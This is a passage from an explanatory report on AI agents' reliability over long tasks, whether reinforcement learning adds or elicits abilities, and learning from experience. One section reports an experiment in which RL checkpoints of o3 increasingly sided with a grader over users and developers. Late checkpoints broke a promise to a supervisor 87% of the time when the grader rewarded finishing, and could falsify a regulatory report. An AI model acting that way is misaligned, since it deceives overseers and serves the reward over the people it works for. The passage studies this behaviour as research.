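| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks about ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. An agent that can't finish an hour's work and a successor that can finish a day's could therefore differ only in their error rates. This weakens the argument that a sudden improvement in agents must come from a new mechanism, although any particular improvement still might.

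Correcting mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and it can take 693 steps instead of 69 before its chance of success falls to about 50%. The base models' weakness at revising their work after a failed test therefore hurts their performance most on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by METR, found that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions.

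The formula's assumptions are often false. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up one number per turn from a list in the prompt and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its error rate rose as it went along. To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The models made more errors on the next turn when more of those earlier answers were wrong.

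This is what one would expect from a predictor, because a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have made them less likely to continue the pattern. The absence of their earlier reasoning from their input may also have helped, as removing the history did for models without this training.

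Real tasks also depart from the formula. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would take to do the task. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord later concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

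*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish whether the failure rate is constant within a task. If some tasks are harder than others, agents tend to fail the hard ones early, so the overall failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Zhao then compared the same first steps in shorter and longer versions of a task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, accuracy on those steps was lower when the task asked for twice as many steps. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. A developer therefore can't safely use the formula to predict performance on long tasks from reliability on short ones.

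### Where an agent's goals come from

In the agent loop, the immediate goal comes from the prompt. A base model continues a log about fixing a bug because the log starts with a bug, and it would just as readily continue one about planning a holiday. RL can add a more lasting tendency, because a process called a grader scores the result of every training task. A model can get a high score by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two strategies look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

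*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI that tested whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of its users or developers. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users or developers who preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how the two copies behave shows whose preference the model follows.

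The team applied this method to four checkpoints from a long RL run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as RL continued, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The results changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between users and developers, or between either of them and an invented EU law.

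The team then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other stated the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
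|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint could therefore keep its word, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a simpler case. When a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, a late checkpoint answered 4.

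The models learned about the fictional graders by predicting documents, much as in pretraining. RL increased their tendency to act on that knowledge. This is consistent with models learning the concept of a grader through prediction and acquiring the goal of pleasing it through RL. But all four checkpoints had already been through some RL, so the experiment can't show how strong the tendency was in the base model.

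It also doesn't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake, because the definition covers a model that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Later checkpoints might also have learned the documents better, but the team tested this and several other explanations, and none adequately accounted for the trend. The released version of o3 had further training, so these figures don't measure how it behaved for users.

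The result suggests that writing goals into an agent's prompt may not be enough to set them. RL helps turn a predictor into an agent, but it can also teach a goal that nobody intended. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a summary of the laboratory's work, calls for research into how RL shapes such tendencies, so that developers can find remedies that still work after further training.

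## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Reinforcement learning can turn a model that occasionally solves a kind of problem into one that usually does. Researchers disagree about whether it can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Experiments on this question are the most direct test of how much of a finished model's ability comes from generative pretraining, because they compare the same network before and after a single stage of training, on tasks where a program can check every answer.

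If RL only brings out abilities the base model already has, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and raising that limit requires better pretraining or mid-training. If RL adds abilities, a model can learn things from its own attempts that it didn't learn from its training text, and the base model is mainly a starting point. Both possibilities are compatible with the view that generative models are a sufficient foundation, since RL is a known method. But they imply different gains from spending more on RL while keeping the same base model.

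### Success within many attempts

Researchers usually study the question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. At k = 1 it measures how reliable the model is, and at large k it measures how many of the problems the model can solve at all. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it within 64 attempts, while a model that succeeds once in a million attempts has only a 0.03% chance within 256.

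The same arithmetic limits what RL can learn from. GRPO, the popular algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question, gives every answer in a group this score:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all the attempts fail, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem. With groups of eight attempts, a model with a 5% success rate produces at least one success in about a third of its groups. If the success rate is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 contains a success, so the model has almost no reward to learn from.

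A rare success also gets an unusually high score. If half of the eight answers are right, each right answer scores 1, but a single right answer among eight scores 2.6. This is a problem if the model was just lucky. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded on a geometry problem for writing "40" without any working. In the same study, training on problems of medium difficulty improved two small Qwen models the most, and leaving out the hardest problems gave better results than training on the full set.

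### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence that RL only brings out existing abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models with up to 32 billion parameters before and after RL, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised the success rate of single attempts at the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts gradually fell.

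Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how RL can raise a model's average score on one attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 95% of the time and the second never. Its average score on one attempt rises from 16% to about 48%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the RL version solves only the first. The results of Yue and colleagues fit this pattern. After RL, more problems had success rates close to 100%, but more also had success rates of zero.

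With enough attempts, a model can also find the right answer by guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. The base model had solved 25 of these hard problems in a set of school mathematics problems, and at least one solution used valid reasoning in 24 of them. The same was true for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. The AIME sample is very small, but guessing doesn't explain most of the base models' success.

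By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores at every number of attempts, including the largest. The small model could therefore learn new solutions that RL on its own attempts had not taught it. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would teach them.

### Longer training and new combinations

In an early reply, *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They trained it for more than 2,000 steps, far longer than most academic experiments. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. This suggests that some of the earlier results reflected short training rather than a limit of RL itself.

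Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They first taught a model individual functions, such as f and g, without showing it the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught the model to combine the functions, and it could use that skill in new settings. RL did not have to supply new knowledge of the functions, but it added an ability that the earlier training had not taught.

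*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* shows that RL can make longer problems solvable even when it trains models only on single steps. Success rates multiply across steps, as they do in an agent's long tasks, so a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem about 0.24% of the time. If RL raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the problem about 17% of the time. The team trained models on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, including one based on Rubik's cube moves, and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before RL, 22.6% became solvable, defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%.

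The team counts this as a new capability. But a model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts would have a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. The original model may therefore have been able to solve some of the problems that looked impossible, but only rarely. To that extent, the two sides describe the same change and disagree about whether to call it new.

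The practical consequences are clearer. At a 0.24% success rate, only about 2% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, so RL can hardly train on the five-step problem directly. At 17%, about 77% of groups contain one. Improving the steps therefore brings the whole problem within reach of RL, and solving it reliably may do the same for longer problems. If this process can continue, a base model's initial success rates don't limit what RL can eventually achieve. In the process, however, the Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

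### Three starting points

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RL creates abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the base model can already do. Qu distinguishes three cases:

- In the amplification case, the base model can carry out the necessary skills and sometimes produces a complete solution. RL makes those solutions more common.
- In the composition-limited case, the model has the separate skills but rarely or never combines them successfully. RL can teach the combination only if some attempts succeed.
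- In the acquisition-limited case, the model lacks at least one of the skills and needs other training first, such as worked examples or more mid-training.

On this account, Yue and colleagues mostly studied amplification, while Yuan and colleagues studied composition, so their results don't contradict each other.

Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, turning 52814 into 28145. G adds three to the first digit, turning 52814 into 82814, and wraps round after nine. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G, and the model received a reward only if every step was right. Qu prepared versions of three small models with different training and then gave them all the same RL. These are the percentages of new problems they solved on a single attempt before and after RL:

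| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

All three models that had learned F and G separately could perform each operation almost perfectly, but two of them gained nothing from RL. A hundred examples of combinations were enough for RL to improve them. Being able to perform each operation is therefore not sufficient for a model to learn to combine them through RL.

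Gemma was the exception, and its results show how hard it is to establish that a model lacks an ability. It had failed all 150 test problems with 64 attempts at each, so by the pass@k standard it couldn't do the task. But on the 2,000 separate problems used for RL, Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes probably gave RL enough correct answers to reinforce.

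The experiment shows more clearly that complete solutions matter than that separate skills do. Models that had learned G only inside combinations almost always failed to carry out G alone, but RL still improved them. Qu accepts that the results don't yet show that testing separate skills predicts anything that counting complete solutions doesn't. Real mathematics is also harder to divide into a fixed list of skills.

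### Two opening tokens

In the amplification case, RL makes existing solutions more common, and a very small change can sometimes have the same effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the first token was a full stop followed by two line breaks, and the second was "Okay". This opening raised the share of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42% to 78%. The RL-trained version of the model scored 75%.

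The team found the opening without using any correct answers. They listed 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write, tried each on 30 problems, and chose the one whose repeated attempts agreed most often. For Qwen3-14B, the same method chose "Alright" and a comma, which raised the score from 72% to 87%.

RL appears to lead models to these openings too. It raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. The base and RL models' predictions differed most for the first two tokens and were mostly similar when the models were given the same opening. When the base version of Olmo continued from openings written by the RL version, it was about as accurate as the RL version.

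The cue made Olmo's answers longer, but length doesn't explain the improvement, because some other openings produced answers about twice as long and scored below the model's normal result. The cue seems to select a style of work. In a sample of 2,000 answers per opening, phrases about checking the work appeared in 97% of those that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To". Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph also raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, while inserting it in the third to sixth paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

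"Okay" has this effect because it opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (worked reasoning written by AI systems) in Olmo's mid-training data. To test the connection, the team replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and repeated the mid-training. When answers began with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data had an accuracy of 2.4%, and it answered one factorisation problem by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. With the same opening, the model trained on the edited data reached 37.2%, almost the same as the 38.3% it reached with "Okay".

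The team also edited the data so that "Okay" introduced questions. With the "Okay" opening, the resulting model wrote new questions instead of solving the ones it was given, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%. In another experiment, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data made "Think duck duck goose" about as effective an instruction as "Think step by step".

These results are strong evidence that a base model can contain reasoning behaviour it doesn't normally use, but weaker evidence that predicting human writing produced that behaviour. The reasoning traces, like the agent trajectories used in mid-training, presumably came from AI systems already trained with RL, so Olmo may have copied some of this behaviour from them. Wang and colleagues tried many openings on Llama-3.1-8B and found no effective cue, which supports this caution. They note that earlier studies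 also found only limited gains from RL on Llama models.

### The choices after the opening

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that an opening recovers much less of the gain. They used Qwen3-4B and 120 AIME problems, on which RL had raised the share of correct answers from 10.0% to 19.3%. At every position in an answer, they compared the base model's most likely token with the RL model's. They used the RL model's token if the two differed, and otherwise let the base model choose the next token as usual.

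The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, but using the RL model's choices there recovered 90.5% of its gain. All of the mixed answers began with "Alright", so the team also tested how much that word achieved alone:

| How the answer was written | Correct on one attempt | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
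| The same, with the base model's top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| RL model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

The choices after the opening therefore mattered more than the opening. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2% were obvious signs of reflection such as "Alright" and "Wait". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" by a fixed rule, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. The RL model seems to have learned when a pause is useful, which a simple rule can't reproduce.

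The figure of about 4% also understates the change. The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 replacements, and every replacement could influence all the text after it. Although the base model wrote 96% of the tokens, the mixed answers were almost twice as long as those it wrote alone.

Both studies found that RL leaves most of a model's token choices unchanged. One way to reconcile their results is that the opening gets the model to reason at length and check its work, while later choices keep that reasoning from going wrong. On MATH-500, starting to reason in the right style may often be enough, but AIME problems are harder and give the model more chances to make mistakes after a good start.

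Difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested their openings on AIME problems from 2024, where Qwen3-14B with its cue matched the version trained with RL. Their model was larger than the one Zhang and colleagues used, and its answers could run to almost 32,000 tokens, compared with about 8,000. A larger model may need less help after the opening, and a shorter limit penalises long reasoning that wanders. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

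The mixed answers also weaken one conclusion from the pass@k studies. With 256 attempts, the base and RL models each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The mixture solved 67.5%, reliably more than the RL model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The RL model had therefore learned useful choices that didn't show up in its own score at 256 attempts, because RL had also made its answers less varied. This doesn't prove that RL created new solutions, since the mixture uses both models at every step.

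### Changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for new abilities in a model's internal activity. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from every stage of a small Qwen model's RL training, so each feature meant the same thing throughout. This lets them detect a feature that is inactive before RL and active afterwards.

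RL changed the model much less in their mathematics experiment. Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in the late layers. RL strengthened some features related to arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and formula formatting, and weakened others related to the problem's content and the connecting text. To test whether the strengthened features caused the improvement, the team added them directly to the original model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% achieved with RL. Accuracy changed much less when the team ignored the format, so much of the apparent gain in mathematics came from presenting answers in a form that the grading program could read.

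Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when format was ignored. The team also found features whose removal made the model much less accurate at arithmetic reasoning. But adding these features to the original model reproduced only a small part of the gain from RL, which suggests that reasoning depends on using them at the right moments.

In another small model, Du and colleagues found 29 school mathematics problems that the RL version solved but the base version got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The base version solved each of them within 64 attempts, so for these problems RL had made existing solutions more reliable. However, school mathematics offers little chance to see RL add an ability, because the base model already has the necessary skills. Training on an unfamiliar task would be more likely to produce a new feature.

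### Reinforcement learning early in pretraining

Most of these experiments start with a fully pretrained model, which makes it hard to tell how much pretraining RL needs. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to copies saved along the way. One copy had been trained on only 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and RL raised its score on school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18%.

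RL also raised the chance of success within 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model's most common solutions more reliable. When the team first trained the model to imitate worked solutions, that training raised success within 32 attempts, but the RL that followed lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing found in earlier studies comes from the imitation stage, not from RL itself.

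This explanation doesn't easily account for the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who also applied RL directly to base models but found that the base models caught up with the RL-trained ones. Their fully trained models may have seen many worked solutions during pretraining, which could have had the same effect as a separate imitation stage. Yue and colleagues also measured success with far more attempts. An advantage at 32 attempts can disappear at 256, so both sets of results may be correct.

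RL was less reliable on the earliest copies. For some copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens, certain runs failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude those runs. RL also helped less on harder competition problems. To increase the gain there, the team tried a model with four times as many parameters and, separately, 10 billion extra tokens of math-rich pretraining data. The larger model started from a higher score but didn't gain more from RL, while the extra data made the gain substantially larger.

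That fits the theoretical argument that RL needs a base model whose answers include enough good ones. It also shows that fairly little pretraining can be enough for simple tasks if the data includes the right material. About a fifth of the original pretraining data was already mathematics, so a model trained on ordinary web text might need much more data before RL becomes useful.

### Limits of the evidence

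The models in these studies had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, and most of the RL runs were short. Qu used 150 updates, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* used 100. Frontier laboratories don't publish comparable figures, but they presumably use far more RL on a much wider range of tasks. If training on solvable problems gradually brings harder ones within reach, short runs would miss much of what RL can do. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the strongest models because the developers don't release the base versions.

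Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics problems that a model answers in one go. An agent can learn from the results of its actions, and Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such interaction is one possible reason why RL produced so little that was new. Qin and colleagues' results on software tasks hint that interaction makes a difference. The post-trained MiMo-V2.5 solved more of the tasks on an average attempt than its base version solved at least once in eight attempts. However, the base model might catch up with more attempts, and post-training included more than RL.

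## Learning from experience and after deployment

Nearly all the RL experiments described so far started from a model trained on human writing. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton think that human data helps an AI system at first and limits it later. A related complaint is that language models stop learning when their training ends, while people keep learning on the job. If either problem can't be solved within generative models, developers may need a different foundation.

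### AlphaGo Zero and self-play

AlphaGo learned Go by studying games between people, as MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) recounts. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and his colleagues presented in 2017, started with random moves and knew only the rules. It learned by self-play, in a loop of four steps:

1. A network looks at the board and gives each legal move a probability, p. It also estimates the result, v, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
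2. Before each move, the program explores about 1,600 continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The share of the search that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than p because the search has looked further ahead.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game and records the result, z, as +1 or −1.
4. Training moves p towards π and v towards z, and the improved network plays new games.

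Apart from a small term that discourages large parameters, the penalty for each position is:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The second part is the same cross-entropy that language models minimise, except that AlphaGo Zero's targets came from its own search rather than from human authors. If the network gave a move a 10% probability and 70% of the search then went to that move, training raised its probability, so the next search started from a better guess.

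After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version later won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games. Master also used some hand-designed inputs, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

Self-play worked so well partly because Go has a perfect simulator. A program can compute the exact result of any move and play very fast, whereas 4.9 million games at an hour each would take about 560 years. Each game also has a clear winner. TMTPost's *AI 没书可读之后，两个 AI 教父赌上了相反未来* compares the board to a referee who never lies, and notes that without one the system would only make random attempts.

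Playing against itself also gave the program useful feedback from the start. Every game has a winner, even when both sides play at random, and the opponent improves only as fast as the learner. An agent that has to book a flight has no such opponent, and if it acts at random, it will fail every time and learn nothing.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't exceed them in important fields, because new theorems and discoveries aren't in the existing data. An AI that learned to reason from human writing 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and one that did so 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People had to test their ideas against the world to move beyond each of these views, and Silver and Sutton think AI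 agents will have to do the same, over months or years.

The main change Silver and Sutton propose is to base rewards on the measured results of an AI's actions. At present, a human judge often rates an answer before anyone knows its consequences. An expert reading a cake recipe can only guess whether the cake will be good, but someone who has eaten it can report how it tasted. A fitness assistant could earn rewards based on a user's heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback could adjust how much each one counts. A little human data could then guide a lot of independent learning. Silver and Sutton accept that this doesn't guarantee goals that people would endorse. Learning would also be slow in fields where results take a long time to arrive, such as drug trials.

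The essay is more favorable to current models than its title suggests. Silver and Sutton write that today's technology, with the right algorithms, already provides "a sufficiently powerful foundation" for these advances. They also admit that game-playing agents never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, and that human data gave language models the breadth those agents lacked. One of their main examples, DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. The small human share, about 0.1%, doesn't show that AlphaProof could have managed without those proofs.

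They also wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". That looks less certain after loss fell steeply at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, though better methods and machine-written data may explain part of the drop.

### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton was more critical in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a language model has no goal, because predicting the next token isn't an attempt to change anything in the world. He also argued that it has no ground truth, because the next token in a training text shows what somebody wrote but not whether it was the right thing to write. The result of a game of Go, by contrast, shows whether the moves were good. Sutton therefore doubted that what a language model learns from text could serve as prior knowledge for an agent that learns from experience.

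This describes a base model fairly, and the frog-and-prize example shows the kind of mistake that can result. But the claim that text contains no ground truth goes too far. Text also records football scores and experimental results, so training penalises a model for wrong guesses about the world, at least the parts that someone wrote down.

The objection applies less well to a model trained with RL, which can reward the model when its code passes tests. In the experiments on o3, the model's behaviour increasingly followed a grader's preferences, which looks a lot like having a goal, though not the intended one. Sutton can still reply that this learning stops when the developers release the model.

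Sutton has since given language models some credit, putting them at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In July 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had left John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, close to the power a human brain uses. His new company is called Oak Lab.

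Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, base this plan on what they call the big world hypothesis. They think the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and need correcting. If they are right, no fixed training set will be enough. But the hypothesis also counts against learning everything in a simulator, which is close to what Silver now proposes.

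### What Silver's company has shown

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing for one of the investors, say the company is building a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining.

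The company has not yet shown whether this works. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* lists no paper, demonstration or benchmark result, and its median forecast for a first public result is November 2027. It gives a 51% chance that the result will come from games or simulated environments, and 5% that it will come from software agents. FutureSearch reports that on November 18, 2026, Silver repeated that the company would start with simulations and aim for recognisable scientific or technological discoveries.

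*David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Induction Labs, a smaller company, trained a model on experience the model had discovered for itself. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out test involving a terminal, the text window for typing commands to a computer. This suggests that an AI's own exploration can produce useful training data. The result would be evidence against the need for pretraining only if the model had started without any.

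### Exploring without a pretrained start

Defenders of pretraining reply that open-ended tasks are too hard to learn by exploring from scratch. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, is a useful test of this claim because the game has a perfect simulator and a clear winner. But unlike Go players, StarCraft II players see only part of the map and make thousands of choices before they learn who has won.

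AlphaStar began by learning to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which made it better than 84% of ranked players. Further training, mostly against versions of itself, took it above 99.8% of them. The DeepMind team found that the human data was critical to its success. Kahn reports that three people who worked on AlphaStar, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, have since joined Ineffable as cofounders.

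By contrast, OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complex video game, learned entirely by self-play and beat the world champions in 2019. But its designers gave it small rewards for progress, such as collecting gold, as well as rewards for winning, so it got human knowledge of the game through the rewards instead of through recorded games.

These cases suggest that an agent can learn without human examples if it gets frequent, informative feedback from another source. Ineffable might provide that feedback through a series of gradually harder simulated worlds. But people would have to design those worlds, and their choices would determine much of what the agent could learn. No public result shows that this approach can produce an agent able to attempt as wide a range of tasks as a language model can from the start.

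Sutton points to animals, which learn to get around without reading anything. But evolution shapes an animal's nervous system before the animal learns anything, which is why a foal can stand within hours of birth. Pretraining may play a similar role for an artificial agent, although it supplies different things than evolution does.

### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from each example or attempt. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks poor sample efficiency is the central weakness of current models. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said these models generalise dramatically worse than people.

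Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He expects the second to have the better career. He thinks that current models resemble the first student, partly because developers design RL tasks with benchmarks in mind. That would explain how a model can score highly on a difficult test and still make basic mistakes at work. He predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do.

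Learning from experience doesn't automatically solve this problem. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 20 years would play about 73,000 games. AlphaGo Zero needed 67 times as many in its three-day run, although it became far stronger than any person.

The comparison with people also depends on the stage of learning. An adult who picks up a new card game in ten minutes already has decades of experience. A pretrained model can also learn a simple new task from a few examples in its prompt. The inefficiency is clearest when developers try to train something new into the model's parameters. Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), identifies this as a basic limitation, because learning from a small, specialised collection of documents after pretraining still takes a great deal of data.

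### Why models stop learning

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters, also called weights, before releasing it, partly because millions of people share the same copy. What it learns from one customer could change the answers everyone else gets, or reveal something private. Malicious users could also teach it to behave badly. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after users had taught it to post racist messages. And if the parameters change every night, earlier safety test results may no longer apply.

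Giving every user a separate copy of the model would limit these problems but cost too much. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte. Developers can instead train a small add-on for each user. An add-on with a thousandth as many parameters would take up about a gigabyte.

The scientific reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after teaching a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. The network rapidly lost the first set of sums as it learned the second.

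An invented network with only two parameters shows how this happens. Its output is:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The old lesson is that the input (1, 1) should give 1. The new lesson is that (1, 0) should give 0. If both parameters start at 0.5, the network gets the old lesson right but outputs 0.5 for the new one. Because the second input is 0 in the new lesson, training on that lesson alone changes only w₁, gradually lowering it to 0. The network then gets the new lesson right but outputs 0.5 for the old one.

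The network could have kept both lessons, since setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1 satisfies them, and training on the two together would find those values. It forgot the old lesson because nothing in the new training penalised getting it wrong. A common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Replay takes extra computing power, and developers can't replay everything a large model has learned.

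Sutton regards forgetting as "totally curable" and bases this on continual backpropagation, a method he developed with colleagues at the University of Alberta. Their 2024 paper in *Nature* mainly addressed a different problem, which is that networks become worse at learning new tasks. When they trained a network on a long series of image tasks, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation keeps a network able to learn by regularly resetting a few units that contribute little, but the network may still forget what it learned before.

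### Three places to keep a lesson

A lesson can go into the model's context (the text it is reading), an external memory, or the model's parameters. Suppose a shop manager asks an assistant for a sales summary on Monday, and it counts refunded orders as revenue. The manager tells it to leave refunds out, then on Friday asks for "the quarterly figures for the board".

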